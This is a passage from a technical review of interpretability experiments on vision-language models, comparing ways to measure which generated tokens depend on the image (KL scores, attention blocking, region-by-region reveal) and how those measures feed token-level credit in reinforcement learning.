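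Removing the image may also change the kind of response the model gives. *To See or To Please* (2026) notes that if a model refuses to answer without an image, the shift from an answer to a refusal produces a high KL divergence. The opening words of a description could therefore score high even if the model would have written the same words for any photograph.

There is little evidence on whether these baselines give the same results for individual words. *To See or To Please* reports one relevant test on Llama 3.2-Vision. A classifier used the model's internal vectors to tell runs with the full image from runs with no image, and it did equally well at each layer when noise replaced the image. The vectors therefore differ from those in full-image runs in both cases, but a word such as "red" might still lose far more probability in one case than in the other.

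A high KL divergence between predictions with and without the image may mean only that the model's predictions are unstable. *PRPO* (2026) therefore also measures the divergence after a tiny random change to the pixels that preserves the picture's content. If that change affects the prediction too, the high divergence is poor evidence that the word depends on what the picture shows.

### Giving credit to individual tokens

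Researchers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and a program checks each final result. GRPO, a common training method, compares the answers and gives every token in an answer the same credit. If only a few tokens depended on the image, most of the credit goes to tokens that had little to do with interpreting it correctly.

According to *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026), PAPO and VPPO decide what the model should learn from by comparing its predictions for the original image and an altered one. VPPO blacks out random patches of the image, then either uses a token for learning or filters it out. PGPO, by Ye and colleagues, gives tokens varying amounts of credit instead. It rescales the token scores within each answer to between 0 and 1. Tokens below 0.4 lose credit, and the highest-scoring token gets up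 to three times the normal amount before a final step restores the total credit.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 46.0% accuracy when trained with PGPO, compared with 45.3% with VPPO and 43.8% with the same training recipe without reweighting. On one set of math problems, taking credit away from low-scoring tokens helped more than giving extra credit to high-scoring ones, and doing both worked best.

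These gains are only indirect evidence that the scores identify the right words. *PEAR* (2026) uses PAPO's single-token estimate but adds credit for tokens that the model was unsure about and that depend little on the image. It still did better than PAPO, averaging 46.3% to PAPO's 45.1% with the 3-billion-parameter model. Evidently, giving more credit to words that depend little on the image can also help.

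The gains also vary with the training setup. When Cho and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a smaller set of geometry problems, PAPO and VPPO beat GRPO by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Training can change the scores. Ye and colleagues found that average visual dependence, measured by KL divergence, rose steadily during PGPO training. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a rise in the later part of the reasoning with its own method, RAPO, but none with GRPO. A ranking of words for one version of a model may therefore not hold for a later version.

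### Which words scored high

Ye and colleagues examined answers to MathVerse math problems whose diagrams contain essential information. Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives had a higher average KL divergence than other words. The researchers then gave GPT-5 each diagram, question and answer and asked it to list the "visual anchors", meaning entities, numbers, spatial relations and geometric attributes that nobody could work out from the text alone. These anchors had a higher average KL divergence than the remaining tokens (t-test, p < 0.001).

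The anchor result is good evidence that the measure picks up visual content, because GPT-5 didn't choose the words by their KL scores. The small p-value adds less evidence than it seems to, because a t-test treats tokens as independent, but tokens from the same answer are related. With many thousands of tokens, even a tiny difference would also be statistically significant.

The gap may also look smaller than it is because they matched anchors to tokens by searching the answer for each anchor's text. If a model reads "5" from a diagram and repeats it three lines later, both may count as anchors, even though the model can copy the second "5" from the first and hardly needs the image for it.

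*PEAR* found a similar pattern in correct MathVerse answers. High-scoring tokens mostly named visual entities and geometric attributes, such as the angles "OAP" and "BAP", while "since", "Therefore" and "thus" scored low. This evidence is weaker because it consists of word clouds and one example rather than a test.

*Visual-OPSD* (2026) also reports high values for objects, numbers and spatial labels such as "left", and values near zero for function words. It compares two versions of the visual context, one with additional evidence, so its scores measure where that evidence helped rather than where the model needed an image at all.

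### Real and invented objects

Ye and colleagues also had the 3-billion-parameter model describe 5,000 COCO photographs, then used the photographs' object labels to separate real objects from invented ones. The real objects had a higher average KL divergence than the invented ones. The researchers conclude that the invented objects come mainly from the language prior.

In Saporita and colleagues' study, right and wrong answers about text in photographs showed the same pattern. But a model that misreads a sign is still using the image, while one that mentions a fork whenever it describes a dinner table may not be.

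Position in the caption could explain some of the difference between real and invented objects. Earlier studies that Shen and colleagues cite found more invented content as answers get longer, and *To See or To Please* found that the image's influence is concentrated in the first half of the answer. If invented objects tend to appear late, they would score lower on average than real objects even if the image mattered equally to both at any given position. Comparing real and invented objects at similar positions would test this.

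### Three per cent of the tokens

Cho and colleagues measured how unevenly the scores are spread. They scored each reasoning token in answers to geometry problems with the single-token estimate, with and without the image. They then selected the top 3% of tokens in each answer, rounding up. These 33,180 of 1,050,423 tokens (3.2%) accounted for 74.1% of the total score.

To check that these tokens use visual information, Cho and colleagues removed the images and instead gave the model written facts about each diagram, such as the length marked on a line. Then they changed the facts. The model's predictions for the selected tokens changed over 17 times as much as its predictions for the rest, measured by average KL divergence. The selected tokens were also more probable with the original facts than with the changed ones in 239 of 282 problems. This is stronger evidence than the 74.1% because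 it tests the tokens differently from how the researchers selected them.

The other tokens may still depend substantially on the image despite the 74.1% figure, because the estimate gives extreme changes much more weight than moderate ones. For example, removing the image might cut 30 tokens in a 1,000-token answer to 1% of their original probability and the other 970 to 75%.

| | 30 tokens | 970 tokens | Share held by the 30 |
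|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability change | −99% each | −25% each | 11% |
| Single-token KL estimate | 3.62 each | 0.04 each | 75% |

In this example, every token loses at least a quarter of its probability, but 3% of the tokens still account for three-quarters of the KL score. The actual figure probably also reflects real concentration, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

### Words that become likelier without the image

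Shen and colleagues kept the sign of the change. For a token with probability $p$ given the clean image and $p^*$ given the noisy one, their score is

$$d=\frac{p-p^*}{\max(p,\,p^*)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. In the colour example, it is 0.75 for "red" and −0.75 for "white". Tokens that score 0.25 or higher are labelled "image-positive", those below −0.25 are "image-negative", and the rest are "image-invariant".

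They applied this to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as it described 500 COCO photographs. Most tokens were image-invariant, including most of those that named objects, whether the objects were in the photograph or invented. A low score is therefore a poor way to tell whether a particular object is real. Image-negative tokens were more often words that don't name objects.

A word can be image-negative without being wrong. If a photograph makes "features" more likely but the default verb "depicts" is still the top choice, blurring the photograph raises the probability of "depicts".

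Tokens within a single name can differ in whether they depend on the image. In one example, "Nintendo Wii console", the first token, "N", and the last, "console", depended on the image, but the tokens between them did not because those words so often occur together.

Shen and colleagues also report that about 95% of invented objects occurred within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while about half occurred within three tokens of an image-positive token. They take this as evidence that the invented objects come mainly from the process of writing text. But the 95% figure is not evidence of a special link between invented objects and invariant tokens, because if two-thirds of all tokens were invariant and scattered at random, more than 99% of words would have one within three tokens.

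They then trained models to put more weight on image-negative tokens in the training text. This reduced the share of captions with an invented object in all five comparisons with ordinary training. For LLaVA-1.5 trained on the larger of two datasets, the share fell from 57.0% to 48.8%.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that emphasising image-positive tokens increases invented objects, but in their table the share of invented objects rose in two comparisons and fell in the other three.

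Surprisingly, training on image-negative tokens helps. These are words in the training text to which the model assigns a lower probability when it is given the image. Giving them extra weight may correct cases where the model misinterpreted the image, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Adding the image piece by piece

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to comparing a word's probability only between the full image and no image. The probability may rise as the first parts of the image appear and fall as others are added. It can end near its starting value even though the image affected it strongly.

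One part of an image can make another part harder for a model to recognise. In one example, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly covered by a fork, but recognised it once the researchers removed the head of the fork from the picture.

Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into regions and searches for an order in which to reveal them. At each step, it adds the region that makes the chosen words most probable when only the regions selected so far are visible, and least probable when those regions are missing. The influence score for a word then adds up how far its probability is above its lowest value at each step:

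$$I=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(p_r-\min_{1\le j\le n}p_j\right)$$

Here $p_r$ is the word's probability with the first $r$ regions visible, and $n$ is the number of regions. The next table compares three invented words for an image with four regions.

| | No regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | All minus none | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.24 |
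| Second word | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Third word | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

The first two words support the objection because comparing the full image with no image gives the same result for both, even though the image clearly affects only the first. The third word shows a weakness in the influence score. The sum starts with one region already visible, so it misses any effect that is complete by then. This should happen less often when the image is divided into many regions, but one patch of a red bus might be enough to predict "red".

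The influence score also grows with the number of regions and is higher when a word's probability rises early. The search may inflate the score, because choosing regions that raise a word's probability also picks up chance variation.

Chen and colleagues mostly tested whether EAGLE finds the right regions of the image. For object words in captions by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the most important point on EAGLE's map was inside the object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative. This is good evidence for the maps, but it doesn't test whether the influence score separates words that need the image from words that don't.

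Chen and colleagues chose visually sensitive tokens for another test by masking the whole image and keeping the tokens that changed by more than 0.2, although they call this kind of comparison unreliable. It may work well enough for finding strongly affected words, since they mainly argue that it misses some dependence on the image.

EAGLE's search is slow because it takes $n(n+1)/2$ steps for $n$ regions by the paper's count, or 2,080 for 64 regions. It took 436 seconds for each caption by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while two gradient-based methods took 22 and 63. It used 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 47 and 97 for the other two. At 436 seconds each, 2,000 captions would take about ten days to analyse. Removing the image takes one extra pass through the model per caption, so it makes sense to score every word that way first and then use EAGLE to check a sample of the low-scoring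 words.

The objection matters less if the question is whether this particular image as a whole made the word more likely. The image barely raised the probability of the first word in the table. EAGLE addresses whether anything in the image could affect the word's probability.

### Why "since" scores both high and low

In Saporita and colleagues' ranking, "since" fell by 53.73% in LLaVA-1.5's reasoning about charts. In *PEAR*, the same word depended only weakly on the image in Qwen2.5-VL's reasoning about geometry. The different models and tasks may be enough to explain this discrepancy, but the experiments also differ.

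| | Saporita and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *PEAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model loses | Text positions' access to the image, nine layers at a time | All access to the image | The image |
| Score | Largest relative fall in any window | KL divergence | Single-token KL estimate |
| Eligible words | Roughly the most common tenth | All | All |
| High scores | Words for relations, steps and context | Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives | Visual entities and geometric attributes |

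The frequency cut explains much of the difference, since it would keep "OAP" and most numbers out of Saporita and colleagues' ranking. The categories also overlap. "Examine" and "subtract" ranked near the top, and both are verbs, a class that scored high for Ye and colleagues.

Differences in scoring could produce some of the disagreement even if the underlying probabilities were the same. If "since" loses 53.73% of its probability, its single-token KL estimate is 0.23, while a number that loses 99% has an estimate of 3.62. If an answer contains both and its lowest score is near zero, PGPO's rescaling would assign a score of 1 to the number and about 0.14 to "since". PGPO would then treat "since" as weakly dependent on the image, even though the word lost more than half its probability.

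Saporita and colleagues' block also left the direct route open, so the probability of an object's name might fall only slightly in their experiment but a great deal when the image is removed. This could explain low scores for common object names, but not a high score for "since".

Removing the image withholds at least as much information as blocking one route in nine layers. If the probability of "since" falls by half under the block but hardly changes when the image is removed, lost information is unlikely to be the cause. More likely, the block disturbed the text positions.

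The baseline matters for words such as "shown" and "examine", which may need a chart but not that particular one.

A common test would use one model and one set of answers, and score every token under three conditions: Saporita and colleagues' block, no image, and a different image of the same kind. It would report the signed log-ratio for each word and use the same minimum number of occurrences throughout. The results for "since" would then help to separate the explanations:

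| Block in nine layers | No image | Different chart | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The block disturbed the text positions |
| Falls | Falls | Hardly changes | The word depends on having a chart |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The word depends on what the chart shows |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The earlier result was specific to that model or task |

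To test whether relational words depend on the image more than words for objects and numbers do, researchers would compare the groups under the third condition, pooling rare words by type so that words like "879" and "toucan" are included. They should compare words at similar positions in the answer and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole answers, since tokens within an answer are not independent.

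## Blocking the image at a chosen point in the answer

Removing the image for a whole answer can show which words change without it, but not when the model needed it. Gupta and colleagues blocked models' access to the image at one step of an answer, then restored it for the rest. They didn't have to rank individual words, because they used a task in which every answer has the same parts.

### A fruit and a math puzzle

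In the Fruit-Math task, the model receives a photograph of a fruit and a written math puzzle about something else, such as crayons or penguins. It has to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in a fixed format, such as "The fruit in the image is apple. The answer to the math puzzle is 7." The photograph doesn't help with the puzzle, and the puzzle normally contains no clue to the fruit, so a model that names the right fruit more often than guessing would allow must be using the photograph. If it names the fruit as "crayons", the word came from the puzzle. With questions about charts, it is harder to tell whether a word came from the image or the text, because the questions mention things that are also in the chart.

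The photographs show 11 kinds of fruit, from 180 strawberries down to 11 mangoes. The models were LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

Gupta and colleagues group tokens by their role in the answer. The main roles are the introduction to the fruit ("fruit in the image is"), the fruit's name, the change of task, the introduction to the math answer, and the math answer itself. Models often strayed from the format, for instance by writing "The fruit is", so the researchers used Gemini to assign the roles in each answer.

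This avoids the problem with Saporita and colleagues' frequency cut, since "mango" counts as a fruit name just as "apple" does. But it only works when the experimenter knows in advance what parts an answer will have, which isn't the case for a free description of a street. Choosing roles beforehand also can't reveal unexpected cases like "showcasing".

Attention to the image rose at the fruit's name in all four models, and attention to the puzzle rose at the math answer. Reversing the two tasks in the instruction reversed the pattern. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, behaved similarly when asked to solve a puzzle and identify a sport from a written passage, so multimodal models may inherit this switching from the language models they are built on.

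The attention scores can also be misleading. Attention to the image stays high for one more step after the model writes "strawberry", when it only has to add a full stop, because the position that holds "strawberry" matches the photograph whatever comes next.

### Lazy and total blocking

Gupta and colleagues used two versions of the block. In LLaVA-OneVision, the input contains the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far, in that order. The model predicts the fruit's name at the position of "is".

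| Connection | Lazy blocking | Total blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "is" reads the image | Cut | Cut |
| The puzzle, the instruction and "The fruit in the image" read the image | Open | Cut |
| "is" reads the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier words | Open | Open |

Lazy blocking closes the direct route, and total blocking closes the indirect one as well.

Qwen2.5-VL received the puzzle and the instruction before the image. Their tokens can't attend to an image that comes after them, so only the markers that follow the image and the words of the answer can pass image information on.

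Both blocks apply to every layer and head at once, whereas Zhang and colleagues blocked selected layers. This avoids having to choose an arbitrary window of layers, but the results can't show where in the model the information moves.

### Do the other weights grow?

It is unclear whether the remaining attention weights are rescaled to sum to one after blocking. Gupta and colleagues leave rescaling out of their notation for the block and mention it only for a separate experiment in which they strengthen attention. The PyPI description of their software, *OTaT*, lists a blocking option but doesn't mention rescaling. They may still rescale, because notation can omit this step. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* simplifies its formulas in a similar way, but its experiments put minus infinity inside the softmax, which rescales the remaining weights.

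Rescaling the remaining attention weights after blocking the image may make little difference on average. In another task, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision gave the image about 7.6% of its attention, so rescaling would increase the other weights by about 8%. The increase could be much larger in individual heads that attend mostly to the image. If the opening token were blocked instead, rescaling would increase the other weights by about 43%, because that token receives about 30% of the attention.

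It is also unclear which version disrupts the model more. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares them by removing the contribution of the opening token in a model that controls a robot. In all 15 starting situations, the robot's planned action changed less with rescaling than without it, even though rescaling changed the output of the attention calculation more on average.

### How often the models named the right fruit

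The table gives the percentage of answers with the right fruit, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points or less.

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, during the introduction | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

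Blocking the image at the fruit's name lowered accuracy in every model, but blocking it during the introduction didn't lower accuracy in any of them. This is good evidence that the models need the image at a particular moment. The models whose attention to the image rose most at the fruit's name also lost the most accuracy under lazy blocking, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

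Both 7-billion-parameter models lost about 18 points more under total blocking than under lazy blocking. This is surprising for Qwen2.5-VL because its puzzle and instruction never received information from the image. A few words of the answer and the markers after the image must have been enough to pass on useful information. This agrees with the earlier finding that the marker opening the model's turn collects much of the information the model needs to name an object. In the smaller Qwen model, the two blocks had about the same effect.

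The smallest model did far worse under lazy blocking, even though that block leaves it more information. Gupta and colleagues found that it more often answered that there was no fruit, or gave a noun from the puzzle, and both always counted as wrong. This doesn't explain why having more information would lead to more of these errors. Perhaps the cause is that lazy blocking leaves image information in earlier positions while removing the image itself, a combination that didn't occur in training.

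The larger LLaVA model improves from 64.9% to 70.9% when the block covers the introduction, but probably not because using the image too early is harmful. The same model scored 70.7% when Gupta and colleagues blocked the instruction after the first full stop. By then it would normally have named the fruit already, and a block can't improve a word that came before it.

Much of the apparent gain comes from the share of answers that named any fruit, which rose from 93.8% without a block to 100% with the instruction blocked. Among answers that named one, accuracy was about 69% without a block and 71% with it. The unblocked answers may have differed in some other way, such as how the model generated them or how Gemini graded them, so gains of this size are not good evidence of an effect.

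### What the models wrote instead

Gupta and colleagues also print counts of what each model answered after a block at the fruit's name. Converted to percentages of 927 answers, they are:

| Answer | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right fruit | 31 | 15 | 55 | 38 |
| A wrong fruit from the list | 11 | 71 | 22 | 9 |
| A noun from the puzzle | 46 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
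| A denial | 1 | 1 | 14 | 44 |
| Something else | 11 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The larger LLaVA model fell back on its language prior, answering "banana" 579 times and "apple" 148 times, which together make up 78% of its answers. The smallest model took words from the puzzle, naming the fruit in the image as "chairs", "cookies" or "exit C".

The larger Qwen model often gave the fruit as "not applicable". Some of its answers continued with a statement that there was no image, although the image was available again by then. Once the model had generated a denial, the text that followed stayed consistent with it. The smaller Qwen model sometimes recovered in the middle of a sentence, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

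These recoveries make accuracy hard to define. The percentages of right answers match the accuracies under total blocking for the LLaVA models, but are 18 and 10 points higher than the reported 37.3% and 28.5% for the Qwen models. This may be because an answer like "not apples; it is a crate of apples" counts as naming the right fruit in the percentages but not in the accuracy score.

### The image comes back too soon

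According to Gupta and colleagues, a model under total blocking has no image information at that step, and its correct answers come from lucky guesses and recoveries. From their counts, guessing seems to explain only some of the correct answers. When the larger LLaVA model answered "banana", it was right 50 times out of 579, or 9%, which is no better than blind guessing because bananas made up 8% of the photographs. But when it answered "strawberry", it was right 18 times out of 19, and the smallest model was right all 69 times it gave that answer. Strawberries made up only 19% of the photographs, so the models must have had information from the image.

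The timing of the block probably explains this. The experimenters wait until the model has written "is", then block only the next token. If that token is "a", the model can use the image again when it writes the name of the fruit. A similar problem occurs when a name is split into several tokens. The smaller Qwen model writes "peaches" as "pe" and "aches", so the block would cover "pe" but not "aches", the token that distinguishes peaches from pears.

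The remaining 15% therefore probably overestimates what the larger LLaVA model can do without the image. Differences between models are also hard to interpret, because one model may write "a" before the fruit's name more often than another. Extending the block until the name is complete would fix both problems.

When an answer is one token long, the model has no later tokens in which to recover image information that was blocked. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used such a task with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model saw a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and was asked for the letter inside a particular shape. The paper identified 32 attention heads that read the letter from the image at the position that predicts the answer.

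With these heads blocked from the image, the model still gave its original answer 88.2% of the time, because positions between the name of the shape and the answer had also received information about the letter from the image. Blocking both paths reduced that rate to 2.6%.

### Accuracy and probability can disagree

Accuracy in a freely written answer and the probability of a fixed word can give different results for the same block. In these invented cases, the model always writes its most probable token, and the block covers one step.

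| Original next word | Probability before | Probability after | What the blocked model writes | Relative change | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 0.90 | 0.45 | banana | −50% | Right |
| peach | 0.45 | 0.40 | apple (0.42) | −11% | Wrong |
| oranges | 0.95 | 0.05 | not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges | −95% | Right |
| an (before "apple") | 0.90 | 0.80 | an apple | −11% | Right |

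Accuracy does not register the fall in probability for "banana", because the word stays the top choice, as in the earlier example. It exaggerates the small fall for "peach", which is just enough to put another fruit ahead. In the third case, "oranges" becomes very unlikely as the next word, but the model writes "not", regains access to the image and then names the fruit anyway. The last row tests the wrong word, because the block applies to "an" and ends before the model reaches "apple".

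Fixed-prefix scoring handles the last two cases better. The experimenter can keep "The fruit in the image is an" as the prefix and block the image when scoring "apple", or score every token of "peaches" with the block in place. Because the text is fixed, the altered model can't generate a different continuation that recovers the answer and hides the effect of the block.

However, a fixed word's probability doesn't show which other words became more likely. It could fall from 0.90 to 0.05 because the most likely answer is now "banana", "chairs" or "not applicable", which are quite different failures. The free answers made these failures easy to tell apart. Recording both the new answer and the original word's probability at the blocked step would provide both kinds of evidence from the same experiment.

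### Blocking the instruction

Gupta and colleagues found that attention to the instruction rises when the model moves from naming the fruit to solving the puzzle, so they also blocked the instruction for the single step after the first full stop. The share of answers that attempted the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2% in the larger LLaVA model, and from 84.2% to 1.2% in the smaller Qwen model. The printed answers end after naming the fruit.

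At that step, the model normally begins its second sentence with "The". This structural word probably doesn't depend on the photograph, but here it depends almost entirely on the instruction.

The two kinds of scoring would again differ. If the experimenter kept the original answer and blocked the instruction only at this step, the probability of "The" would fall sharply, but the probabilities of the remaining words in the sentence would hardly change because the instruction would be available again. In free writing, losing that one word removes the whole second half of the answer.

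The share of puzzles the models attempted is the useful measure here, because they rarely solved them. Even without a block, fewer than 4% of the math answers were right, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Gandikota and colleagues found a similarly specific effect when they asked a model to list letters from right to left. They identified 16 heads that read the part of the instruction specifying the order. When they blocked those heads from reading it, the model still listed the letters, but in its usual left-to-right order 98.4% of the time.

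### Blocking the words already written

Blocking the earlier words of the answer at every step caused the most obvious damage. The larger LLaVA model kept repeating phrases, as in "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit", and rarely reached the puzzle.

| | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, no block | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, earlier words blocked | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, no block | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, earlier words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
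| Named a fruit | 93.8% | 25.9% | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| Named the right fruit | 64.9% | 16.3% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Right, among answers that named one | 69% | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Attempted the puzzle | 83.9% | 2.7% | 84.2% | 0.7% |

The third row, calculated from the first two, suggests that the models could still recognise fruit about as well as before but lost track of where they were in the sentence. The comparison is imperfect because the answers that named a fruit may have involved easier photographs, but it shows that a fall in accuracy of almost 50 points needn't mean that the model lost information from the image.

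The results of Gandikota and colleagues support this interpretation. When their model lists several letters, it uses the letters it has already written to determine where to continue. When they blocked information flow from the last letter to the comma after it, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the flow to that comma from the colon that introduces the list left 99.8% of answers unchanged, so the repetition wasn't a general effect of blocking. In COCO photographs, a similar block made the model name the same object twice in 79.6% of cases.

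Blocking the opening token at every step had no such effect. The larger LLaVA model named the right fruit in 71.1% of answers and attempted every puzzle. Geva and colleagues, however, found that blocking the opening token substantially lowered the correct word's probability in their text-only models, so the safest choice of control seems to depend on the model and the measure.

### Strengthening attention at the right moment

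Gupta and colleagues also tested whether timing matters by increasing attention instead of blocking it. They gave models a photograph and a caption that disagreed about where two objects were, and asked the models to give both versions. In one example, the caption puts a bed above a bicycle, while the photograph shows the bicycle on the bed. The larger LLaVA model attended mostly to the caption, even when describing the photograph, and got both relations right only 21.3% of the time.

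They then increased its attention to the image by a factor of about 11 at the first token of the photograph's relation, and did the same for the caption at the first token of the caption's relation. The share with both relations right rose to 49.8%. The larger Qwen model, which already attended to the right source, improved only from 50.7% to 53.4%.

Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer instead lowered the LLaVA model's score to 8.6%. The two versions differ in more than timing, because the successful one also increased attention to the caption. The comparison is fairer for the photograph's relation, since both versions increased attention to the image at that point. The model got this relation right 24.3% of the time without either increase, 52.9% with the timed increase and 15.1% with the constant one.

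## When a small drop does not mean the image was unused

Gupta and colleagues cut off the image for one step of an answer and then restored it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut it off from a chosen point until the end in *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, later revised and renamed *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*. In many of their experiments, accuracy hardly fell. The model may have had no more use for the image, but their comparisons show two other possible explanations: the text may already contain what the model needs, or the model may have stored it earlier, while it could still read the image.

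### Blocking until the end of the answer

A model stores the keys and values of every earlier position in every layer. Each new position reads from these stored states, so the model doesn't recompute its whole input each time it adds a token.

Osaka and colleagues block the generated tokens from attending to the image tokens from a chosen layer upwards, from a chosen answer token onwards, or both. They leave the stored states unchanged, so if a question token has already attended to the image, later tokens can still get that information from it. The block therefore tests only whether the model needs further direct access to the image tokens.

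The loss of accuracy is the drop, in percentage points, from a matched baseline. Some experiments also block the flow of information from the image to the question's positions, which can lower accuracy by itself. In those experiments the baseline has the same restriction, so the loss includes only the additional drop caused by the later block.

The main task was to count objects in generated pictures of coloured shapes, as in "How many blue objects are there in the image?" The models either picked an option straight away or reasoned step by step first.

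### Direct and step-by-step answers

In the revised paper, direct answers from InternVL3-14B lost accuracy when a block starting in the early layers kept the question's positions from attending to the image. They lost little accuracy when the block covered only the marker that opens the model's turn or only the generated tokens. Step-by-step answers did lose accuracy when the block covered the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed the same contrast.

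To check whether the instruction to reason caused the loss seen in step-by-step answers, Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the reply to begin with "Answer:", so the model had to answer at once. The loss did not appear. This rules out the instruction as the cause, but not the length of the answer, because a block covering a hundred tokens has more chances to do damage than one covering a single token.

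A step-by-step answer may depend on the image for only part of its length. The first version of the paper measured the number of layers, counted from the bottom, in which the generated tokens needed access to the image to keep accuracy within five points of normal. The table gives the results for counting by colour.

| Model | Layers in the model | Needed for a direct answer | Needed for a step-by-step answer | Average tokens, step by step |
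|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 25 | 34 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 | 21 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 43 | 52 | 183 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 20 | 26 | 105 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 36 | 36 | 75 |
| InternVL3-38B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 66 |

Step-by-step answers were about 50 times as long as direct ones but required image access in at most nine more layers. On 100 yes-or-no questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B stayed within five percentage points of its normal 80% accuracy when it could read the image only in the first 28 layers and only while generating about the first 32 tokens.

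The two versions are hard to reconcile on direct answers. In the table, InternVL3-14B's generated tokens needed access to the image up to layer 36, but in the revision, cutting off that access had little effect on the same model. The revision is probably the better guide because it tests the question, the marker and the generated tokens separately, so the layer numbers in the table may be unreliable.

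### When the text already contains the fact

In one set of experiments, Osaka and colleagues gave the model text along with the picture. A complete description listed every object's colour, shape, size, location and angle. A partial description replaced each colour with "not provided", and a third text of the same length was unrelated to the picture. They then blocked the image from the start of the answer.

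With the complete description, the loss was small in both models. With the other two texts it remained, so what mattered was having the colours in writing, not having more to read. Blocking the image can cost almost nothing, then, even when the question is entirely about the image. (InternVL3-14B showed this clearly for single questions but not for follow-up questions, where the three texts made little difference.)

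A model's own answer can supply the missing fact in the same way. In the follow-up task, the first question is which quarter of the picture contains the only red triangle, and the fixed reply is, for example, "lower_right". The second question is how many blue objects are in that quarter. That quarter contains two objects besides the triangle, so the model needs the colours of both.

For each free answer by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the researchers found the point just before it first stated one of these colours, and the point at which it had stated enough to settle the count. They blocked the image from one point or the other. These are the losses in percentage points:

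| Could the second question read the image? | Blocked before the first colour | Blocked after enough colours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| No | 29.0 | 1.4 |

The losses are 16 right answers out of 96 and 27 out of 93 in the first column, but none out of 85 and one out of 72 in the second.

Blocking the image from a fixed position gives the same result. By token 64, some answers had stated enough colours and others had stated neither colour. When the question tokens could attend to the image, all 42 right answers in the first group stayed right after the image was blocked from token 64 onwards, while the second group fell from 27 right answers to 23. When the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, the second group fell from 62 to 29. All these answers were 64 tokens long when the block began, so length alone doesn't explain why some still depended on the image and others didn't.

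This still doesn't prove that writing the colours made the image unnecessary, because an answer that has named both colours is also further along, and the model may already have computed a count. No independent annotator checked the rule for deciding when an answer had stated enough.

*Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from EAGLE's) comes closer to showing the cause because the researchers chose which fact the text stated. They wrote conversation histories of equal length that stated one fact about an image and left out another, made the image unreadable, and asked about each fact. For example, if the image shows a red mug and a clock but the assistant's reply mentions only the mug, they test whether the model can still give the time once the image is unreadable. They measured how strongly the model favored the right answer over a wrong one, and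 corrected this score using the same test with made-up words.

On 80 images, losing access to the image lowered the score by 1.78. Stating the fact raised the score by 3.87 when the image was unreadable, and reduced the benefit of having the image by 2.22 (95% interval 1.85 to 2.58). The stored text held no reliable trace of facts that the reply left out. This difference between stated and omitted facts also held when the model wrote the earlier description itself.

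A late word such as a count can therefore score near zero because the words that depend on the image are the earlier ones that name the colours. The same can happen with chart answers scored after their reasoning.

### The same words with different stored states

Fixed-prefix scoring keeps the visible text the same, but two runs with the same text can have different stored states. Osaka and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by replaying identical prefixes.

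They fed the first 64 tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers to the follow-up question back to the model in two runs. The follow-up question's positions could read the image in only one of them. In both runs, the generated tokens lost access to the image from token 65 onwards. Each run had its own baseline, in which those later tokens kept their access.

The loss was larger when the question tokens could not attend to the image, whether the prefix came from a run with or without that access. Since the words were identical, the difference must have come from the stored states. When the question tokens had attended to the image, the states at their positions still held information that the rest of the answer could use.

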